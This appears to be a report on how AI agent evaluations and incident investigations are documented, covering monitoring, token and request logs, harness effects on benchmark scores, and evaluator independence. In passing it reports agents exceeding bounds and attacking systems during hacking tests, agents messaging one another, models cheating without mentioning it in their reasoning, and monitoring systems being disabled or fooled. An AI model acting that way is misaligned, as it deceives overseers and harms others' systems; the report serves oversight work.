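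Martin thinks the summer's incidents shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests: "You just don't test without monitoring." In AISI's misconfigured test, the agent's actions set off a security alert, but in the later test that led to AISI's incident report, up to three days passed before an alert. One successful alert is therefore little evidence of what else the monitoring would catch. Evaluators should state which events trigger an alert, whether anyone watches during the runs, and what stops an agent automatically. Without those details, readers may assume that a single reported incident was the only one.

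## What do token counts and request logs let other researchers check?

Token counts show how much text a model processed and generated to get a result, and request logs show when each request was made and which version of the model handled it. With both, other researchers can judge whether two success rates are comparable and whether an evaluator has published all its runs. They can't tell from these records why an agent acted as it did.

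### What a token count includes

A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The provider, the company that runs a model and answers calls to it, usually counts four kinds:

- input tokens, which the model reads
- output tokens, which the model writes
- cached tokens, which are input that the provider has already processed in an earlier call and reuses at a lower price
- hidden reasoning tokens, which the provider charges for as output but doesn't show to the customer

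An agent's input grows quickly because a model has no memory between calls, so the harness typically sends it the whole history again at every step. If each step adds s tokens and a run takes N steps, the model reads this many tokens in total:

s × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

A run of 500 steps that each add 1,000 tokens produces a transcript of half a million tokens, but the model reads about 125 million tokens in total because it rereads the transcript at each step. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens for new input, 50 cents for cached input and $30 for output, and the model writes 400 of the 1,000 tokens in each step. The run would cost about $71 with caching and $630 without it.

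Evaluators should therefore report each kind of token separately. They should also say whether a run's token budget (the most tokens it may use) includes history that the harness resends. Otherwise, two evaluators could both report a budget of 100 million tokens even though one agent could do much more work than the other. Cost is also useful, because other researchers can use it to estimate the price of repeating a run, and defenders can use it to estimate what an attacker would pay. But prices change, so a cost without token counts soon becomes hard to interpret.

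### Why a success rate needs a budget

AISI's tests from spring 2026 show how much a result can depend on the token budget. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

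AISI's plot of average steps completed against tokens spent shows that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The 30% success rate therefore applies to that budget and is probably not the most the model could achieve. Because there were only ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval is also wide, from 11% to 60%.

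AISI also reported how many runs each part of each curve was based on. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had no runs beyond 10 million. Without this information, readers might give the right-hand end of a curve as much weight as the left, or assume that the oldest models had failed at a token budget AISI never tested them at.

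The exact version of the model also matters. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten runs. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time, so the newer one's higher score may reflect greater capability or just chance. Researchers can investigate this only if the records identify which checkpoint was used in each run, because both have the same product name.

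Retries can change a result even more. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 51% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. An evaluator could honestly publish any of these figures. The 30% figure is relevant to an attacker who gets a single chance, and the 97% figure to one who can keep trying unnoticed, so evaluators have to report how many attempts their figure allows.

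### Costs and discarded runs on AISI's hardest range

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

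GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Leaving that run out gives 11 successes out of 11, with a Wilson interval from 74% to 100%. Counting it as a failure gives 11 out of 12, with an interval from 65% to 99%.

Either choice supports the same conclusion here, but an evaluator could make a weak model look strong by discarding several failed runs. Discarded runs are a particular concern in an incident report because an agent can crash its own environment. If the evaluator blames faulty infrastructure and discards the run, it loses evidence of the agent's behaviour. A report should therefore list every run that started and why each one ended.

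Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The hourly costs were similar, at roughly $11 and $10, so the newer model was cheaper because it finished sooner. Individual runs varied widely. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who could launch several agents and stop at the first success would care more about the fastest runs than the median.

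AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router made the test easier by letting the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines meant to block access. The $168 is therefore the cost of a somewhat easier attack than AISI had designed. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, so the range was not trivial, assuming that model had the same opening and a comparable budget. But nobody can work out from the median how much the error lowered the cost. Network records could show which runs used the opening and when, and repeating the test with the router fixed would measure the difference directly.

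### How much the harness contributes

The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

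*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains the two setups when discussing an earlier model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between calls and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

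| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game. The $48,100 run produced the lowest score in the table, so readers can't tell from cost alone whether a run gave the model its best chance. With the adapted harness, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score.

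Results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary even more. It scored 13.3% on the public set of games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changes that kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. With these changes, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used a sixth of the output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in a harness that suits its own model, but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with OpenAI's.

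In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 95% from GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Part of that score comes from retries. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. They disclosed this rule, so readers know not to credit the harness with the whole improvement.

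Hacking tests have the same problem. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The ranking therefore partly measured how well each model worked with the first harness.

A standard harness allows fairer comparisons between models, while an adapted one better shows what a skilled user could achieve. The harness also matters for incident reports because it affects how a model behaves, as OpenAI found when, after the Hugging Face attack, it tested a model with a public product's harness and instructions. Other researchers can't tell whether an incident is likely to recur elsewhere unless the evaluator publishes the harness or describes it in detail.

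### What a request log holds and who keeps it

A request log has an entry for each call to a model or network service. For a model call, the entry should give the time, the exact model version, the settings, the number of tokens of each kind, the response and any error. For a network connection, it should give the time, the destination and the amount of data that moved. Up to three parties may keep such records of one test:

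- The evaluator's harness usually has the fullest record, including the task and the commands. The evaluator could also edit it most easily.
- The model's provider has a record of the calls it answered and charged for. It may not know which task a call belonged to or what the agent's commands did.
- The network operator, often a cloud company, can record where data went, including connections from programs that an agent left running. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator generally can't read it.

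If the evaluator's and the provider's separate logs contain the same calls, with the same times and token counts, the evaluator could hardly have removed or invented a run without the provider's help. Such a match would be strong evidence that the published set of runs is complete for that account. It would not cover calls through another account or runs on the evaluator's own computers, which are possible with open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

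Matching logs can't show that the evaluator interpreted the events correctly. They might confirm that an agent contacted a company's server at 14:05, but not whether the agent thought the company was real.

The value of a match also depends on how independent the records are. If an evaluator's log copies its token counts from the provider's bill, the two will always agree. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI developed the models, ran them and conducted the test, so even a perfect match between two of its systems would have left readers relying on one company; the separate record was Hugging Face's log. When AISI tests a model that an outside developer runs, that developer can keep its own record of the calls, so AISI's counts are in principle easier to check than OpenAI's.

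### Working out why two totals differ

In an invented case, an evaluator publishes 100 transcripts containing 1.0 billion tokens, but the provider billed the evaluator's account for 1.3 billion. Both totals count text only once, when the model first reads or writes it, so the difference does not come from resending earlier text. The extra 300 million tokens equal 30 runs of average length. There are at least four possible explanations for the difference, though a reader might suspect that the evaluator hid 30 runs.

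| Explanation | How it creates the gap | Log field that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing runs | The evaluator did not publish every run | Run identifier, compared with the list of transcripts |
| Retries | The harness repeated failed calls, and the transcripts show only the last attempt | Attempt number and error code |
| Hidden reasoning | The provider charged for reasoning that it did not pass on | Count of reasoning tokens |
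| Analysis calls | AI graders or monitors used the same account | Label giving the purpose of each call |

Analysis calls alone could easily account for the whole gap. An AI that read all 100 transcripts once would use a billion tokens, so reading fewer than a third of them would be enough to explain the gap. Anyone who compared METR's usage at OpenAI with the transcripts it was studying would have found a large mismatch with this innocent cause.

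Suppose the provider's log shows that 50 million of the extra tokens went to graders, 30 million to failed calls and 100 million to hidden reasoning. The remaining 120 million belong to 12 runs that have identifiers but no published transcripts. Only those 12 runs still need explaining, and readers can calculate how much they could change the results. If 40 of the 100 published runs succeeded, the success rate for all 112 is between 36% and 46%. If none of the published runs contained an incident, the share of all runs that did could be as high as 11%.

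Without these fields, the reader would know only that 300 million tokens were unaccounted for. Matching totals would be weaker evidence than matching individual calls, because errors can cancel out. For example, the evaluator might have left out 30 runs and accidentally counted 300 million tokens twice. Comparing individual calls could also reveal entries that an agent had falsified or that a sandbox reset had erased.

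### What a summary of the reasoning leaves out

Providers often replace a model's raw reasoning with a summary. METR read the raw reasoning at OpenAI, but AISI saw only summarised reasoning from models it tested. A summary can be enough to follow an agent's plan, but it is much less useful for establishing the agent's motive or when it realised something.

AISI could not establish that moment in its own incident. An agent might wonder whether its target is real, dismiss the idea and return to it 50 steps later, and a summary could reduce all of this to a remark about checking the environment. Researchers also can't tell whether a vague phrase came from the agent or the summariser. Summaries hamper searches for rare thoughts the most. For example, METR found passing thoughts about alerting a human in only a handful of agents, and a summariser could easily have dropped such a thought.

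Raw reasoning also has limits, since the models in AISI's cheating study often didn't mention their cheating in it. But researchers who have it can at least compare what an agent wrote with what it did.

Token counts show how much shorter a summary is than the original reasoning. If a call used 20,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 400, the summary is 2% as long as the original. Investigators can also use the counts to decide which calls to ask the provider about, such as those where reasoning rose sharply just before an agent went out of bounds. They would still need the raw text of those calls to tell whether the agent was weighing up a rule or struggling with a software bug.

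The setup that gets the best performance from a model may also leave investigators the least to read. ARC Prize's adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between calls, but ARC Prize describes that reasoning as opaque, so the tester cannot read it. An evaluator that uses such a harness for hacking tests should arrange in advance for the provider to keep the raw reasoning and release it after an incident.

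### What evaluators should record and report

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, base their proposals on accident investigations in fields such as aviation. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups: the system, which includes training and the harness; the context, which includes the task and tools; and errors in the agent's own observation, understanding or decisions. They argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools to test these explanations.

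They list a limited token budget among the contextual factors, which is another reason to disclose the budget. An agent about to run out of tokens may take a shortcut it would otherwise have avoided.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what an incident report should include from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request. The same division suits token accounting. The evaluator can put budgets, totals, model versions and the number of discarded runs in the report, and store the full request log until an investigator needs it. The log has to exist by then, so the evaluator must decide what to record before the first run.

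STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under the standard, developers should identify the model version they tested, describe how they tried to get the best performance from the model, and report the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. These requirements would apply equally well to hacking tests. But STREAM deals with capability results, so a report could meet it in full without accounting for every run or explaining an incident.

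Much of the necessary recording is already automatic. AISI's Inspect software logs the model, its settings, the limits on each run, any errors and the tokens used. It separates input, output, cached and reasoning tokens when the provider reports them. An evaluator can also set it to keep the raw requests and responses. Inspect records the commands an agent runs in the sandbox but not every connection those commands open, so the evaluator needs a separate network log to establish where data went.

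With a small table drawn from these logs, readers could answer many of the questions that the summer's reports left open. Each row would cover one run and give its start and end times, the model and harness versions, the prompt version, the budget, the number of tokens of each kind, whether the run had open internet access, and why it ended. For AISI's July incident, 122 such rows would have helped readers separate the effect of the faulty prompts from that of the messages agents left for one another. The table would contain no commands or reasoning, so it would reveal very little about how any agent carried out an attack.

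## How is an evaluator's independence assessed?

Readers can assess an evaluator's independence by examining each of its ties to the developer it evaluates. They need to know who pays the evaluator, whether either side owns part of the other, what the developer provides for free, who chose the evaluator and can dismiss it, who set the evaluation's scope, who controls the report's text, and how well the people involved know each other. An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but needs their permission to see their records.

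A tie suggests which way an evaluator might err, though it doesn't make a finding wrong. An evaluator with friends at a company is more likely to play down the company's faults, so a harsh finding from that evaluator is more convincing than a mild one. Readers can take this into account only if the evaluator discloses the tie in enough detail.

### Who has published criteria

Most of the published criteria come from organisations with a stake in how they are applied. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces that the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In the policy summary on its website, METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its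 reports.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The forum's open letter adds demands for evaluators who work inside a developer. AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of AI developers, led a broader proposal. In it, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for four safeguards:

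- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor
- cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors
- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit

Three of the co-authors work at METR, so evaluators helped write the rules for judging evaluators. Their practical knowledge is useful, but readers should give more weight to criteria that are inconvenient for the people who wrote them.

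### Money, shares and free credit

If a developer pays for an evaluation, the evaluator's next contract may depend on whether the developer liked the last report. METR avoids this by relying on donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

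Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite approach. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks clients to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It turns down fees that depend on the result. Outside its evaluation contracts, it also turns down grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates. Refusing result-dependent fees prevents the crudest kind of influence, but a client can still decide not to hire the same evaluator again.

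*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic accepts that this is unsatisfactory. It says the money should come from a pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the staff and managers whose work depends on the partnership have more to lose. It is hard to see how this arrangement fits the standard of financial and operational independence that Anthropic published four weeks later.

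An evaluator that refuses company money can still depend on its donors. METR's donors include AISI, which is also a partner and may have METR review its July incident. METR is therefore less financially independent of AISI than of OpenAI or Anthropic. METR's website lists AISI as a donor but doesn't give the amount. A METR report on AISI should state the amount, its share of METR's income, and whether any further grant was under discussion. The same three facts would be enough in a report on any other funder.

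Anthropic's criterion concerns evaluators that own part of a developer, while the forum's letter concerns developers that own or govern an evaluator. Apollo Research also bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on its evaluation. This matters because an evaluator's employees may hold shares even if the evaluator holds none. Evaluators should declare shares and options held by the organisation, by the people who worked on the report and by their households. Donors' holdings are relevant too. METR's ban on donations covers developers' employees, but the wording on its website doesn't mention developers' shareholders.

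Free credit is a payment in kind. METR used about $400,000 of it at OpenAI, roughly 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments it had recently raised. Its total use is larger, since it accepts what it calls significant amounts from several companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Even if the total were $5 million, it would equal only 7% of those commitments. METR could probably replace the credit more easily than its access to unreleased models, which donors cannot buy. An evaluator should therefore declare the value of the credit, any special access, and which parts of the work it could not have done without them.

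### Choice, scope and text

Developers under investigation have usually chosen their own investigators. OpenAI chose METR and Redwood Research, and Anthropic chose METR, as announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, describes it as normal practice for developers to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That may be efficient for testing a model before release, but after an incident it lets the developer decide when outsiders investigate and how closely.

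A report should disclose who approached whom, whether the developer considered other evaluators, who could end the work early, and how much notice they had to give. It should also list the evaluator's earlier work on the same models. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, less than two weeks before copies of that model joined the message board at OpenAI. An evaluator in this position has a reason not to conclude that its earlier tests missed something. The risk of bias was small here, because OpenAI's research model did most of the damage, but it will grow if the same few organisations both test models and investigate incidents involving them.

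Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and to widen an audit's scope when problems emerge. An evaluator without that freedom can still publish what it requested and what it received, as METR did at OpenAI.

A developer can have several powers over an evaluator's report, and they are easy to confuse. A veto lets it stop the report, a right of redaction lets it remove passages, and a right to comment lets it argue for changes. When METR's team moved into Anthropic in October, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions can be true, and a report published three weeks later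 shows how much the difference between a veto and a right of redaction matters.

That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and METR adds that both sides were unsure how to interpret much of the material. But readers get the conclusions with little of the evidence behind them, so an evaluator's freedom to publish its conclusions matters less than its freedom to publish the evidence.

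METR handled the problem about as well as its terms allowed. It had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other evaluators should disclose the same things, as well as how many rounds of comments the developer made and whether any of them changed a conclusion.

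### Friendships and shared offices

Personal ties are harder to measure than payments, and evaluators tend to describe them vaguely. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The six METR employees embedded at Anthropic have even closer contact, because they use the company's equipment and workspace. This closeness helps an evaluator learn how a company works in practice, but it also makes criticism more awkward, because the evaluator's staff will keep seeing the people they have criticised.

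A phrase such as "strong social ties" could describe a casual friendship or a marriage. In the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is relevant, but a complete answer would also include when discussions about the appointment began, because the prospect of a post can create a conflict of interest before the appointment starts. Nothing Curi reports suggests that the relationship affected the findings.

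An evaluator can declare personal ties to a developer without publishing details of its employees' private lives. For each report, it could say whether any author has a partner, relative, housemate or close friend at the developer, how senior that person is, and whether they work on the matter under investigation. It should also say whether anyone stepped aside from the investigation as a result.

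### The ties of four evaluators

The table applies these questions to METR, Irregular, AISI and Frontier Security. A blank cell is not evidence that the organisation has no such tie or has failed to declare one.

| Tie | METR | Irregular | AISI | Frontier Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, including AISI; no AI companies | The developers whose models it tests | The British government | Customers for its evaluations |
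| Equity in developers | | | | |
| Free credit and model access | Free credit, unreleased models and internal records | | Models with their filters switched off | Not needed for Kimi K3, which is open-weight |
| Who chose the evaluator | The developer | The developer, as a customer | AISI investigated its own test | Frontier Security |
| Who set the scope | METR and the developer, by agreement | | AISI, for its own incident | Frontier Security |
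| Who controls the text | METR, subject to the developer's redactions | | AISI, for its own incident | Frontier Security |
| Friendships and shared offices | Strong social ties, a shared research centre and six staff inside Anthropic | | | |

METR has the most ties in the table partly because it has disclosed so much. Judging the four evaluators' independence by counting ties would penalise METR for its candour and make an evaluator that disclosed nothing look independent. Comparisons are fair only once every evaluator has answered the same questions, which is a good argument for making disclosure mandatory, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

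### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to verify that the developers keep their safety commitments. He cited a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Within days, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not.

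Gyges objects mainly to the personal ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the same test. Gyges sensibly proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. Readers would learn much more from such a review than from METR's general statement about social ties, and the review would cost little compared with METR's budget.

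The essay also argues that METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes few of them work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The six people METR later placed at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. They can't observe everything the company does, but a small team can still find serious faults if it chooses where to look. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a single researcher, working inside Anthropic for a few weeks earlier that year, disabled or fooled the company's systems for monitoring its agents "with modest effort". Such work can show that a safeguard is weak, but not that nothing else is wrong, which is closer to what the public would expect a bank supervisor to establish.

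Gyges points out that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so an evaluator that accepts them but refuses cash isn't fully financially independent. The essay also traces indirect links between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient Giving had funded, and more recently received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had also funded.

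Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the RAND money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof, so the suspicion shouldn't count for much. The documented part of the chain still shows that a ban on company money can leave an evaluator with donors whose wealth depends partly on the company. However, a $10 million grant is only about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026, so losing one would probably not threaten its survival.

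The essay treats METR's lack of legal authority as the least important of its objections, but it may be the most important. Anthropic invited METR in, and Gyges argues that Anthropic can throw it out if it doesn't "play nice". There is some evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But the review only criticised an argument, which did Anthropic little harm. A better test would be whether METR kept its access after a finding that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model.

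Some of the disagreement comes from the word "check". METR can discover and publish facts about Anthropic, but it can't order the company to do anything. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR made a similar distinction. METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more strongly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to METR's reports as sources of information. Gyges also blames METR for not correcting the comparison, and METR could easily have published a short correction.

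A second group of critics objects to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger. Curi reports that people have singled out individuals at METR for these links. Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

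Friendship with a company's staff would tempt an evaluator to play down a problem, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous would tempt it to exaggerate one. An evaluator could have both biases, and they might not cancel out, because they may affect different parts of a report. For example, the belief could shape how an evaluator interprets an agent's motives, while friendship could soften what it writes about the managers who left the agent unsupervised.

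Defenders of the evaluators say expertise is scarce. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judging what models can do. This explains why evaluators have ties to the companies, but it doesn't make those ties harmless. It also means that METR would be hard to replace, and that a replacement might have worse ties. Accenture, for example, may have fewer personal ties to Anthropic, but it takes money from Anthropic and depends on its products.

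METR's other defences are that it charges no fee and discloses its ties. Charging no fee removes an important incentive, though METR still depends on access. Disclosure is valuable too, and even Gyges praises METR's candour and uses METR's own statement as evidence of the social ties. But disclosure only makes readers aware of a conflict. If the conflict is serious, whoever has it must step aside or a second evaluator must check the work.

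### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best experimental evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law there required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

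The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
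- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate pollution. Repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters.

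The trial provides strong evidence that a company should not both choose and pay its auditor. It also supports Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture. But because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can tell how much central payment would have achieved alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors might have kept winning work no matter who paid them. Developers don't pay METR but do decide whether to invite it, so METR is already in roughly that position.

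Random assignment would be hard to copy for AI incidents. Gujarat had many approved auditors who could all take the same measurements. Only a few organisations could have investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they differ in skill. Choosing at random between two or three evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the friendliest, although all of them might have friends at the developer. Each evaluator would also need enough staff and the security clearance to start at short notice.

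Re-checks carry over better for some findings than for others. A second team can search the same transcripts again, recount the runs that went online or repeat a sample of timestamps. It would struggle to re-measure an agent's motive, because two careful readers may interpret the same cryptic passage differently. For countable findings, the sample need not be large. If a second evaluator re-checks a random fifth of them and always recognises a false one, the chance of catching at least one of m false findings is about:

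1 − 0.8^m

If a second evaluator checks a random fifth of the findings, the chance of catching at least one false finding is 67% when five are false and 89% when ten are. A single false finding would be missed four times out of five, so the second evaluator should always check the few findings on which the main conclusion depends.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a regulator, which could impose the new auditors on plants, receive the reports directly and penalise plants that exceeded a numerical limit. The investigations of 2026 depended on developers' consent, and there is no comparable limit on the number of attacks an agent may make on other people's computers. Developers could voluntarily set up a common fund and a list of evaluators, but any of them could leave after an unwelcome report. The trial therefore doesn't show how well such a scheme would work among companies that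 are free to withdraw.

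## Does employing former lab staff make an evaluator less trustworthy?

A past job at an AI lab is a weak reason on its own to distrust an evaluator's report. Current ties to the lab matter more, such as shares, a legal duty to keep quiet or talks about a new job. Readers often can't tell whether these ties exist, because the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, has no specific question about recent jobs or job offers.

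Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes staff moving back and forth between AI companies, the charities that fund safety work, and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that particular people have sold their shares or changed their views, and answers that the problem is the structure, not anyone's intentions. Few people would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar links to oil companies.

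This is a fair argument about public confidence, but it is less useful for judging a particular report because it doesn't distinguish between someone who left a lab five years ago and owns no shares in it and someone who left last month and owns a million dollars in shares.

### Who has moved

The documented cases differ a good deal:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, whose website lists Cunningham among its technical staff. According to Bak-Coleman, METR credited Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI.
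- Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an AI standards organisation, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, according to the Guidelight biography that Bak-Coleman quotes.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and later co-wrote a report by the evaluator Transluce that covered OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- An Anthropic employee left to work at METR shortly before Curi reported the move in September 2026.

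In the other direction, Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding. Cunningham's credit doesn't show that Cunningham judged OpenAI, since someone may be credited for maintaining test software without having a say in the conclusions.

The job talks do expose a gap in AEF-1. Its checklist question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation, so METR could correctly answer no. METR disclosed the talks anyway in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. A less candid evaluator could have answered no without mentioning them.

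AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and a conscientious evaluator would take that to include a recent job or a pending offer. But each evaluator decides what counts, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's recent employment in the checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Evaluators had a large part in writing these rules. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

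### How a past job could bend a report

The possible effects don't all favour the former employer.

| Tie | Likely effect on a report about the former employer | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options | Milder | Selling them |
| Confidentiality or non-disparagement terms | Milder, or missing facts | A written release from the company |
| Loyalty, or pride in past work | Milder | Staying away from one's own work |
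| Grievance | Harsher | A check by someone without one |
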